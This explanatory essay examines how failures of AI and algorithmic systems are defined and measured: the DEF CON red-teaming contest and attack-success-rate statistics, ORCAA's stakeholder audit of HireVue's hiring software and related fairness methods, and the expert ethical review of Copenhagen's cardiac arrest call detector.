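Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, observe that AI companies often accept that their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. If the public has no part in the process, the designers make the value judgements. The essay compares this with the early days of social media, when companies relied on employees' instincts about what to remove, and those employees often underestimated the harms to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues present no new data on red teams and acknowledge that outsiders have little opportunity to study them.

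The DEF CON contest avoided some of these problems. The organisers published the wording of the challenges and admitted people with no technical training. They also based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out principles such as privacy and protection from algorithmic discrimination. The challenges therefore had a public source, but participants still tested for harms that others had chosen. Someone who rejected the Blueprint's principles would have had little reason to accept the verdicts.

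For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who organise or take part in red-teaming. One, an AI safety practitioner, defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", without specifying which human. Singh and colleagues conclude that identifying a model failure requires a judgement about what ought to happen, and note that security testers make similar judgements when they decide what counts as a vulnerability.

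They therefore classify risks by whether people agree about them, rather than by whether they concern security or ethics. They borrow the terms "consentive" for risks whose definition and danger people agree on, such as leaks of private information, and "dissentive" for risks on which people may disagree, such as unfairness. This distinction fits the evidence better, because security experts disagreed about Copilot's system prompt even though it raised a question of confidentiality.

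A dissentive risk became public in February 2024, when Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. According to Singh and colleagues, observers widely attributed the images to a hidden anti-bias measure that added diversity terms to users' requests. Some people thought a model should not repeat historical bias, while others considered the correction ahistorical or "woke". A more detailed description of the images would not have settled this disagreement. Tests of political slant in chatbots have the same problem.

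The interviewees also disagreed about whether to call such tests red-teaming. One practitioner disliked the term for content testing because it treats ordinary users as adversaries. Red-teamers deliberately seek out failures, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter such failures. An auditor gave the example of a model that draws every nurse as a white woman, and suggested that people may care less about the flaw if nobody asks the model for pictures of nurses.

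Singh and colleagues favour documenting disagreements and discussing them with developers before publication, rather than assuming a consensus that does not exist. A contest with prizes needs a quicker method. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* run by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, a submission succeeds if two of three judges approve it. The association may change the judging criteria at any time without notice. A two-to-one approval counts the same as a unanimous one, so the ranking doesn't show which harms divided the judges.

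### When success rates can be compared

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) considers successful. People use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately.

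A comparison fails the first condition if the testers count success differently for each method. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. With the first method, the testers collected 392 responses to each harmful request and picked the most promising one, but with the second they collected only one response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to judging a new medical treatment by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

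Errors by the judge can violate the second condition. The measured rate depends on how often the judge recognises real successes and how often it accepts failures by mistake:

- measured success rate = (share of real successes accepted × true success rate) + (share of failures accepted × (1 − true success rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows the calculation for 100 attacks on each system.

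| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge accepted | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge accepted | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but it mostly misses successful attacks on system A and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on system B. System B therefore looks more dangerous than it is. A tester can correct for this by checking the judge's errors separately for each system, but only after someone has decided what counts as a success. When people disagree about the harm itself, there may be no agreed answer to check the judge against.

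The requests may also be poor examples of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The number of valid tests therefore ranges from one to eight, depending on how strictly the policy is read. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for two of OpenAI's models.

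The DEF CON results cannot be used to rank the eight models either. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' explanation that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with additional safety layers. The contest is better evidence that particular failures are possible, since one revealed card number proves that a model can leak it, whatever the success rate.

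### Instructions change the measured failure rate

The organisers' wording can affect what testers find as well as how judges assess it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some did not tell testers what counted as harmful, while others defined each category in detail. The researchers then simulated 22,500 attempts against five models, using the same attacking program throughout and varying its instructions. They could analyse 20,812 of the responses.

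The measured failure rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not, although the same program judged every response on the same scale. The definitions may not explain the whole difference, because the sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Human testers might also react differently from a program. Still, the result complicates the advice to define flaws clearly, since a definition that helps judges agree may also change how many failures testers find.

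The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model did. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of one kind is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. Before deciding what to test, an auditor could learn about those harms by asking the people affected how the system might fail them.

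## HireVue: asking each stakeholder how a hiring tool could fail

HireVue sells software that records job interviews and can score the candidates. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, to look for unfairness in one of its products. ORCAA began by asking HireVue's staff, a customer and organisations that represent candidates how the product could fail. It arranged their answers in an ethical matrix, a grid of stakeholders against concerns. The DEF CON organisers, by contrast, had written their list of harms before anyone started testing.

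### From dairy cows to algorithms

The bioethicist Ben Mepham introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to help people judge new farming technologies. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) describes a version whose rows list the affected groups, usually producers, consumers, farm animals and wildlife. The columns list three principles that Mepham adapted from medical ethics: respect for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Each cell states what one principle would mean for one group. For example, autonomy means a choice of foods for consumers and the freedom to behave naturally for cows.

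Mepham applied the matrix to bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that raises cows' milk yields by 12–15% on average. Some American farmers who used it increased their profits, but others probably lost money. Treated cows fell ill more often, and most American milk had no label telling consumers about the hormone. The United States licensed the hormone in 1994, but the European Union extended its moratorium indefinitely in 1999. Mepham and colleagues could use the same matrix to reconstruct an ethical case for each decision. The American case gave more weight to farmers' freedom and economic benefits, and the European one to animal welfare and possible health risks.

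Some users score each cell from −2 to +2. Mepham and colleagues call adding up these scores a "serious misuse", because the scores are imprecise and the cells do not matter equally. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) explains that few people would reject the three principles, so the principles give opponents a common starting point. But people who accept all three can still disagree about which matters most in a particular case. *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'* (Schroeder and Palmer, 2003) concludes that the matrix is good for finding relevant facts but offers no way to weigh them.

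O'Neil and Gunn adapted the matrix to algorithms in a 2020 book chapter. They kept stakeholders as the rows but replaced the fixed principles with the stakeholders' own concerns. *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives groups with distinct concerns separate rows, so a matrix for a hiring tool would have one for older applicants, who may worry about ageism. O'Neil accepts that the discussion of each cell is subjective and would probably go differently with other participants.

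A drawback of this change is that O'Neil and Gunn's version depends more on who takes part. Mepham's columns include fairness, so evaluators must consider it even if nobody mentions it. O'Neil and Gunn's columns can capture a problem that no ethicist would have predicted, but they leave out any problem that nobody raises.

### A small matrix for a hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain wants software to score video interviews for its graduate trainee scheme. An auditor using O'Neil's method first defines the use case, meaning who will use the software, on whom and for what decision. Here the software invites the top fifth of applicants to meet a manager, rejects the bottom fifth and leaves the rest to a recruiter.

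The auditor then identifies the stakeholders and asks representatives of each group how the software could fail or succeed for them. Their answers become the columns. Finally, the auditor colours each cell according to how likely the problem is, how many people it would harm and how badly. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, ORCAA uses red for grave harm to a stakeholder or a breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow for lesser worries, and green where the system meets the stakeholder's objectives. The supermarket's matrix might look like this:

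| | Software rejects suitable people | Manner of speaking affects the score | Recruiters review more interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most applicants | Yellow: they lose a chance of this job | Yellow: an accent could cost them points | Green: a person hears them |
| Applicants who stammer | Red: every employer that uses the software may reject them | Red: the score reflects their stammer and not their ability | Green: a recruiter can allow for the stammer |
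| Supermarket | Yellow: it loses good trainees | Red: it may break discrimination law | Yellow: it pays for more staff time |

Applicants who stammer need their own row because errors affecting them would be hard to see in an average. If ten of 1,000 applicants stammer, wrongly rejecting five of those ten adds only half a percentage point to the overall share wrongly rejected.

The last column contains a conflict, because more human review would help applicants who stammer but the supermarket would have to pay for it. Under ORCAA's method, the auditor has to balance such concerns without a formula. The colours at least show what is at stake for each side, and they can guide later tests. For chatbots, ORCAA recommends that red-teamers cover at least every red cell.

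### One product and the people ORCAA asked

According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit took place in April and May of that year and covered one use case, ready-made assessments for hiring early-career candidates, including students. Candidates answered interview questions on camera and played psychometric games. Algorithms then scored them in eight areas, such as communication, problem solving and dependability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered those in between.

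The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which can predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales or performance reviews. ORCAA also judged accuracy only by whether the algorithms predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. It concluded that they did, but this does not show whether people with high scores are good at the job.

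ORCAA asked the stakeholders, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" Within HireVue, it interviewed data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. Outside the company, it interviewed Integrate Advisors, representing neuro-atypical candidates; Jopwell and re:work, representing minority candidates; one HireVue customer; and a researcher on AI fairness. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that the auditors had also interviewed job candidates, but ORCAA names only organisations that represent them. These organisations may know what happened to hundreds of candidates, but few of those candidates will have chosen them as spokespeople.

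### Dealbreakers and task lists

ORCAA entered the answers in a matrix and discussed with HireVue which concerns were most pressing. They looked for any that could stop the algorithm from working at all, or that at least one group would regard as a "dealbreaker", making the system unacceptable to that group however well it served the others. Looking for dealbreakers protects small groups, because a large benefit to employers cannot cancel out a grave harm to a few candidates.

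However, ORCAA and HireVue chose among the concerns that the outside stakeholders supplied. The published report does not include the matrix, so readers cannot check which concerns they set aside. A dealbreaker concern led to a list of tasks for HireVue, but it did not give anyone a veto over the product.

The report has four of these lists, with 20 entries in total. They cover bias in the scores, assessments that might not work for every candidate, candidates who opt out, and candidates who do not understand how the software will judge them. HireVue had completed or begun six of the entries before the audit and completed four more after it. The other ten were still in progress or planned. One planned step was a survey of whether some groups are less willing to take virtual assessments. The survey addresses a failure that no analysis of scores would detect, since people who never take the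 assessment have no score.

### When a difference between groups counts as failure

HireVue already had a numerical failure criterion for bias in the scores before ORCAA arrived. An assessment failed if its impact ratio fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, so the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93. HireVue treats this as no evidence of a practically significant difference, provided that the sample includes at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall.

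A ratio below 0.8 does not always count as a failure. If the sample is small, or if the ratio is only slightly below the line and two other measures look reassuring, HireVue considers the result inconclusive. It also runs a z-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could have produced the difference, and treats a probability below 5% as statistically significant. For two equally large groups, this means a z value of about 2 or more. Three invented cases show how the tests interact:

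| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 200 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Pass rates | 75% and 70% | 60% and 45% | 75% and 70% |
| Impact ratio | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| z value | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Practically significant? | No | Yes | No |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes | Yes |

HireVue would release the first assessment and withhold the second, because it withholds any assessment that fails both tests. The third has the same pass rates as the first, but with 10,000 people the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. HireVue would presumably call this partial evidence. In such cases it recommends that employers not use the assessment to disqualify candidates, and it tries to reduce the difference or gather more data.

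This criterion is clear enough for two auditors to reach the same result, but the 0.8 threshold has no special moral significance. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jake Appel, said in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring* that employers can tune their tools to the rule and "be just that racist but not more racist". He still thought that a limit developers can understand and obey makes accountability possible, and that people should discuss whether four-fifths is the right limit.

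HireVue applied the tests to gender, age, race and ethnicity. It could consider religion and disability only for some customers, because employers often do not collect data on them.

### Who should judge a short answer?

The audit found that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer, without scoring them, because the recording was inaudible or contained too little speech. HireVue had introduced this step because some groups might suffer if an algorithm scored answers with little content.

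The audit prompted an analysis, which found that the software set aside videos from some ethnic groups for human review more often than those from others. A main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave disproportionately often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for accurate scoring, then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap in review rates between groups.

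Whether it also made the process fairer depends on whether human review helps candidates. A reviewer might recognise nerves or a badly worded question behind an "I don't know" that the algorithm would mark down. But a reviewer might also be prejudiced, or take so long that the job goes to somebody else. The software might also send candidates with head or face coverings to reviewers more often, and ORCAA wrote that it was unclear whether this would help or hurt their chances.

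HireVue had therefore added human review to prevent one kind of unfairness, then reduced it to prevent another. Equal rates of human review are easy to measure, but minority candidates may care more about whether their chances of getting the job improved. ORCAA did not report how the change affected these chances. HireVue's ordinary tests might detect a large fall in a group's pass rate, but they could miss an effect on a small number of candidates because the average would barely change. HireVue was also considering a follow-up question such as "Could you say more?", which might help candidates without requiring HireVue to choose between the algorithm and a human reviewer.

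### What "work as advertised" supports

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and reported finding no operational risks for clients who used them. Near the end of the report, it cautioned readers not to interpret its "areas of concern" as looming risks or as failures to meet "some widely-agreed standard". The concerns came from listening to stakeholders, and ORCAA wrote that there are few hard and fast rules in questions of fairness.

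These statements are compatible but rest on different standards. The "as advertised" finding is based on HireVue's own claims and the legal guidelines on hiring, while the areas of concern record what other people expected or feared. In Lyytinen and Hirschheim's terms for information systems, ORCAA reported no correspondence failure but several possible expectation failures. A headline with only the first result omits most of what the stakeholders contributed.

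The evidence for the first result is also limited. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents and met its experts, but it did not report the actual pass rates of any group (the 75% and 70% are only illustrative). It accepted HireVue's word on which remediation steps were complete. Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted the auditors' access, but that their approach focused on how the algorithm affected stakeholders. The auditors did not examine the algorithm's code or training data.

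Some stakeholders worried that a data breach could expose candidates' videos. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about security too, because cybersecurity was not its field, and noted that the company had obtained three security certifications. Relying on specialists is reasonable, but ORCAA did not report checking whether the certifiers' criteria covered what the stakeholders feared.

So a reader may conclude that HireVue had a documented procedure for withholding assessments with large differences between certain groups, and that ORCAA considered the procedure adequate for this use case. The audit is good evidence that people had these concerns, because ORCAA asked them directly. It is weak evidence of how large the differences were, and no evidence that HireVue's custom assessments were fair.

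### Scope, access and publicity

HireVue claimed more than this in its press release (HireVue, 2021), which quoted the "work as advertised" sentence and called the early-career assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the use case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. Alex Engler, a data scientist who had read the report, objected that HireVue had used "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that its assessments in general were free of bias. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), he pointed out that the audit had not examined the products that critics disliked most, such as those that analysed faces or predicted performance at work.

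HireVue had a motive to seek good publicity. Kahn (2021) reports in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that a privacy organisation complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue started to remove facial analysis before the audit, and ORCAA included this removal in the task lists. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

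People disagree about who limited the scope. Zuloaga said that HireVue was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case that would raise hard questions about fairness. HireVue therefore had at least some say in what ORCAA examined.

O'Neil declined to comment on the audit to Engler or The Markup, so Appel answered for the firm. He argued that fairness concerns depend on context, and that an auditor has to stay within one context to explore them deeply. If an audit seems too narrow, it might be better to audit more contexts than to make each audit shallower. This defends the method well, since questions about "hiring software" in general would probably not have uncovered the problem with short answers, but it does not justify publicity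 that applies the result to other products.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends that auditors examine a representative sample of a vendor's models and have direct access to some combination of its data, code and models. It contrasts the HireVue audit with that of Pymetrics, whose auditors analysed source code and data for seven models, including some they had selected at random. It suggests that under clear professional standards, ORCAA's work might count as a case study or review instead of an audit. Frida Polli, the chief executive of Pymetrics, said more bluntly that ORCAA had asked questions, HireVue had answered them, and "nobody confirmed anything", though as a competitor she had an interest in criticising the audit.

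The Pymetrics auditors could verify that the company's process met the four-fifths rule, but that rule does not cover people who abandon a test or cannot use its format. ORCAA identified such people but did not measure how badly the software served them. An auditor could do both by asking stakeholders what to test and then running those tests on the company's data. Appel described ORCAA's usual work similarly, as translating stakeholders' concerns into statistical tests.

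HireVue also controlled how people could use the report, though its own press release had quoted a single sentence from it. To download the report in 2021, Engler had to agree not to share it in any way, so he could not quote the passages that supported his criticism. Zuloaga disputed that this was a true nondisclosure agreement and said the company wanted people to read the report but not to quote it "haphazardly".

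Brookings also worries that an auditor who depends on clients for money may hesitate to criticise them. Appel blamed problems with the release of audit results on missing legal standards, and he wanted the law to require companies to disclose the results. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turn her down because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they cannot fix. Her remark suggests that companies with the most to hide may avoid voluntary audits. A few places have since made such audits compulsory, including New York City for hiring tools. But even a compulsory audit can mislead, and in *Scaling Laws* (2026), Frazier and O'Neil discuss how auditing may create a false sense of security.

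### Explainable Fairness

*Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) later set out a more exact way to decide whether a difference between groups is unfair. The auditor chooses an outcome and the groups to compare, then measures how the outcome differs between the groups. People with the relevant authority decide which factors could legitimately explain a difference. The auditor then accounts for these factors and checks whether the remaining difference exceeds a limit.

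O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, illustrates the calculation with car insurance. She uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same:

- outcome = c + β₁ × race + β₂ × value of the car + β₃ × credit score + error

The auditor looks at β₁, the difference associated with race after controlling for the car's value and the credit score. If β₁ is very small or statistically insignificant, the auditor can stop. Otherwise, there is an unexplained disparity.

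The choice of legitimate factors can reverse the verdict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a hiring assessment, and the auditor divides them by whether they have done an internship:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with an internship | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Passed, without an internship | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Passed overall | 64 of 100 (64%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

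The impact ratio is 48 ÷ 64 = 0.75, so the assessment falls short of the four-fifths rule. But candidates with the same experience pass at the same rate in both groups. If internships are a legitimate factor, there is no unexplained disparity and the assessment passes. An employer might say that internships prepare people for the job, while a candidate who could not afford to work unpaid might say that they mainly show who had money. Both can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the tool has failed.

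ORCAA does not claim to resolve such disputes. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* discusses American mortgage lenders, who consider applicants' credit scores. These scores are lower on average for Black and Hispanic people, partly because mortgage payments have long counted towards them while rent payments have not. ORCAA considers it a question of ethics and policy, "not a math problem", whether lenders may use the scores to explain differences in refusals.

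ORCAA helped Colorado's insurance regulator put into practice a law restricting unfair discrimination by insurers. The regulator consulted stakeholders and began with racial differences in life insurance. Its draft rules let insurers account for policy type, payout size, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant racial difference of more than five percentage points in approval rates would trigger further tests. The law also prohibits discrimination by sex, so gender, a legitimate factor in the test for racial differences, would itself need justification in a test for sex discrimination.

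The method would have made the HireVue verdict more precise. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the kind of conclusion she wants auditors to reach: a student loan system set fair interest rates, meaning that average rates differed by less than one percentage point between racial groups after adjusting for credit scores. Someone who rejects credit scores as a factor can see exactly where they disagree with the auditor. They could not do this with "works as advertised", which specifies neither the limit nor the factors that the auditor accepted.

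### Scoring the threats to each interest

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) proposes a more structured way to connect a system's properties with the people they affect. Auditors list the stakeholders' interests, then score the system on metrics such as accuracy, bias, transparency and data security. In a relevancy matrix, they estimate how much a poor result on each metric would threaten each interest.

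The example is software that grades students' essays. The example covers two of a student's interests, privacy and non-discrimination, and two metrics. One metric is societal bias, meaning systematic disadvantages that reflect bias in society. The other is how well students know what data the software collects and what happens to it.

| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data |
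|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Privacy has a great deal to do with secret uses of data and little to do with bias. Transparency about data matters somewhat for non-discrimination because the developer might use students' essays to update the software, which could worsen existing bias.

Each combination of interest and metric gets a pair of values, one for how well the software performs on the metric and one for how relevant the metric is to the interest. Suppose the software scores well on bias but poorly on transparency. For privacy and transparency, the pair is (low, high), which indicates a serious threat. For non-discrimination and transparency, it is (low, medium), which indicates a lesser one. Bias is highly relevant to non-discrimination, but the software's good score means that this pair indicates no threat.

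Brown and colleagues want auditors to score the metrics and judge their relevance separately, so that different teams can do each task and notice circular reasoning. Separating the tasks also helps people who disagree about a verdict see where they differ. For example, a school and its students may accept the same low score for transparency but disagree about how much it matters. Such differences are harder to trace in ORCAA's colours, which combine likelihood, the number of people affected and the severity of the harm in a single judgement. But ORCAA asks stakeholders directly what they fear, whereas Brown and colleagues do not require auditors to interview them.

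The relevancy matrix can show serious threats to two conflicting interests, but it has no rule for choosing between them. For example, to measure bias, the auditor of the essay software may need to know the students' ethnicity or their parents' income, and collecting this information intrudes on their privacy. Brown and colleagues suggest that regulators examine the interests they are entitled to regulate, while other readers apply the interests they consider relevant. A privacy regulator and an equality regulator could therefore use the same matrix and give the school opposite advice.

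HireVue's incomplete data on religion and disability raises the same conflict. A candidate who would rather not tell employers about a disability may accept that nobody can test the software for bias against disabled people. A candidate with the same disability who suspects the software has already marked them down may want employers to collect the data.

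## Copenhagen emergency calls: expert ethical review of a cardiac arrest detector

In autumn 2020, Copenhagen's emergency medical service began regularly using a program that analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. A randomised trial of the program had already ended, but its results were not published until January 2021. In the trial, the program recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. A panel of experts then reviewed the system's ethics. ORCAA could ask organisations that represent job candidates how HireVue's product might fail them, whereas the Copenhagen panel had to consider patients who are unconscious during the call and callers who don't know that software is analysing it.

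### How the software works

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises one sends an ambulance with a doctor and tells the caller how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing on the patient's chest to keep blood moving. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without CPR. Copenhagen's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of arrests. Callers' descriptions can be unclear, and each dispatcher encounters only 10 to 20 arrests a year.

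The software converts the conversation into text. Another program then estimates the probability of cardiac arrest, second by second, from everything said so far. If the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, the estimate rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, the estimate may cross a preset threshold. The dispatcher's main screen then shows an alert, which the dispatcher may ignore.

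An earlier version of the software also used background noise, because a patient's gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest. Passing buses and scraping chairs set off false alarms, so the designers restricted the software to words, accepting the loss of some true signals.

### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the software that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The service received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected arrests, and the researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of these to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls, while in the other 2,661 the software recorded the alert without displaying it. After the researchers removed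 false alarms and certain other calls, such as repeated calls about the same incident, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. But across all the calls the software processed, it recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

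The trial could have detected only a large benefit. It compared dispatchers on arrests that the software had already detected, and they recognised 90.5% of those without alerts. Even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the trial was planned around. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about two points worse with alerts to seven points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. Blomberg and colleagues also note that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them.

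### One shared goal and three possible measures

The software succeeded as a detector. It found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and in calls where they saw its alert and recognised the arrest, the alert came about 20 seconds before they recognised it. But its stated purpose was to assist dispatchers, and the trial found no significant improvement in how many arrests they recognised, how fast they recognised them, or how often they started CPR instructions. They missed 22 arrests with the alert on the screen. An auditor who tested only the software's detection would therefore have passed a system that had not been shown to help anyone.

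The effect of the alerts on survival is unknown because the trial did not measure it. The researchers told the panel that a study of survival would need several centres or about eight years. Even eight years might be too short, since at the trial's rate a Copenhagen study would include only about 3,900 arrests in that time. If 10% of patients normally survive, that would give a good chance of detecting a rise to 13%, but not to 11%. A rise to 13% seems unlikely, because alerts can only help patients whose arrest the dispatcher would have missed or recognised later.

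Zicari and colleagues write that everyone involved, from the caller to the hospital system, shares the goal of saving the patient's life. The difficulty was therefore in choosing how to define failure. Survival follows most directly from the shared goal but takes years to measure, whereas detection is quick to measure but may not save anyone. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 review, states that such tools need evidence of clinical validity and safety as well as technical performance. The Copenhagen service had evidence mainly of technical performance.

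### From scenarios to tensions

The panel used Z-Inspection, a process that Roberto Zicari and others had been developing since 2018 to assess AI systems. It builds on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people can understand how a system reaches its results). They then set seven requirements. People must be able to make informed decisions and oversee the system, and the system must be reliable and secure. Those responsible for it must protect personal data, make its workings understandable, avoid discrimination, consider its effects on society and the environment, and answer for the outcomes.

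About 30 people took part in the main assessment, including philosophers, cardiologists and other clinicians, public health researchers, lawyers, social scientists, AI engineers and patient representatives. The panel excluded the company that had built the software, to avoid a conflict of interest, but worked closely with the researchers who had commissioned it. Two of these researchers, Blomberg and Christensen, ran the trial and co-authored the review. Zicari and colleagues therefore call it a "self-assessment" by independent experts together with the system's owner. One advantage of this arrangement was that the researchers supplied anonymised data from which the panel could reproduce the trial's results, although the model itself remained a trade secret.

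The panel began with socio-technical scenarios, which describe who uses a system, what each person expects from it and how they affect one another. Callers want instructions they can follow, and dispatchers want correct information. Relatives want to know that nobody made a mistake, and may look for someone to hold responsible if the patient dies. The company wants profit and a good reputation. The scenarios contain much the same information as the rows of an ethical matrix, but here the experts worked out most of the expectations themselves.

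Four working groups then listed problems independently, in their own words, so that no single view could influence everyone. Each group matched its problems to the EU principles and requirements, and a joint workshop merged the results into ten ethical issues and nine "tensions". A tension is a conflict between two values that arises when people use a technology in a particular way. Zicari and colleagues found that the experts raised issues easily but could have discussed them "interminably". Using the fixed EU terms forced the experts to reach a common result, but it lost some ethical nuance.

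The table pairs three of the issues with the closest tension and recommendation.

| Issue | EU requirement | Tension | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data may not cover enough languages and accents | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and accuracy | Broaden the data, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the software |
| The software raises more false alarms than dispatchers do | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and efficiency | None |
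| Dispatchers cannot see what caused an alert | Transparency | Accuracy and explainability | Show what contributed to the alert |

The panel classed eight of the nine tensions as "true dilemmas", meaning that any AI system for the same problem would face them. This seems too pessimistic for the tension between fairness and accuracy. The software missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect, and the panel proposed training it on more varied calls. If that worked, the software would become both fairer and more accurate. Calling the conflict a true dilemma could give the software's owner an excuse not to address it.

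### How many false alarms is one arrest worth?

The tension between safety and efficiency is harder to remove. The software's false positive rate was only 2.6% of calls without an arrest, but fewer than one call in a hundred concerned an arrest, so false alarms far outnumbered true ones. The published rates, applied to all the processed calls, give about 940 true alerts and 4,370 false ones, a false discovery rate of 82%. By comparison, dispatchers were wrong 44% of the time when they suspected an arrest.

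Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, but also sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens to people who were not in cardiac arrest. That is 28 unnecessary dispatches for each additional arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in the total.

The system's designers deliberately prioritised catching arrests over avoiding false alarms, because they considered a missed arrest much more harmful. The panel agreed that withholding CPR from someone who needs it is worse than giving it to someone who doesn't. Prolonged CPR can break a healthy person's ribs, but a conscious person would probably fight back before that happened. The main risk of a false alarm is that other patients wait longer for an ambulance, and the trial did not measure such delays.

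If recognising an arrest during the call raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, recognising the 54 additional arrests would mean two or three more survivors, with about 560 unnecessary dispatches for each one. The patient's family may think this is obviously worth it, while a stroke patient waiting for an ambulance may disagree, even if both accept the same figures.

False alarms may also make dispatchers less attentive to true ones, which the panel called "alert fatigue". If so, dispatchers could recognise more arrests under a stricter threshold, even though the software detects fewer. Blomberg and colleagues recommend working to reduce false alarms for a similar reason, to make alerts more relevant.

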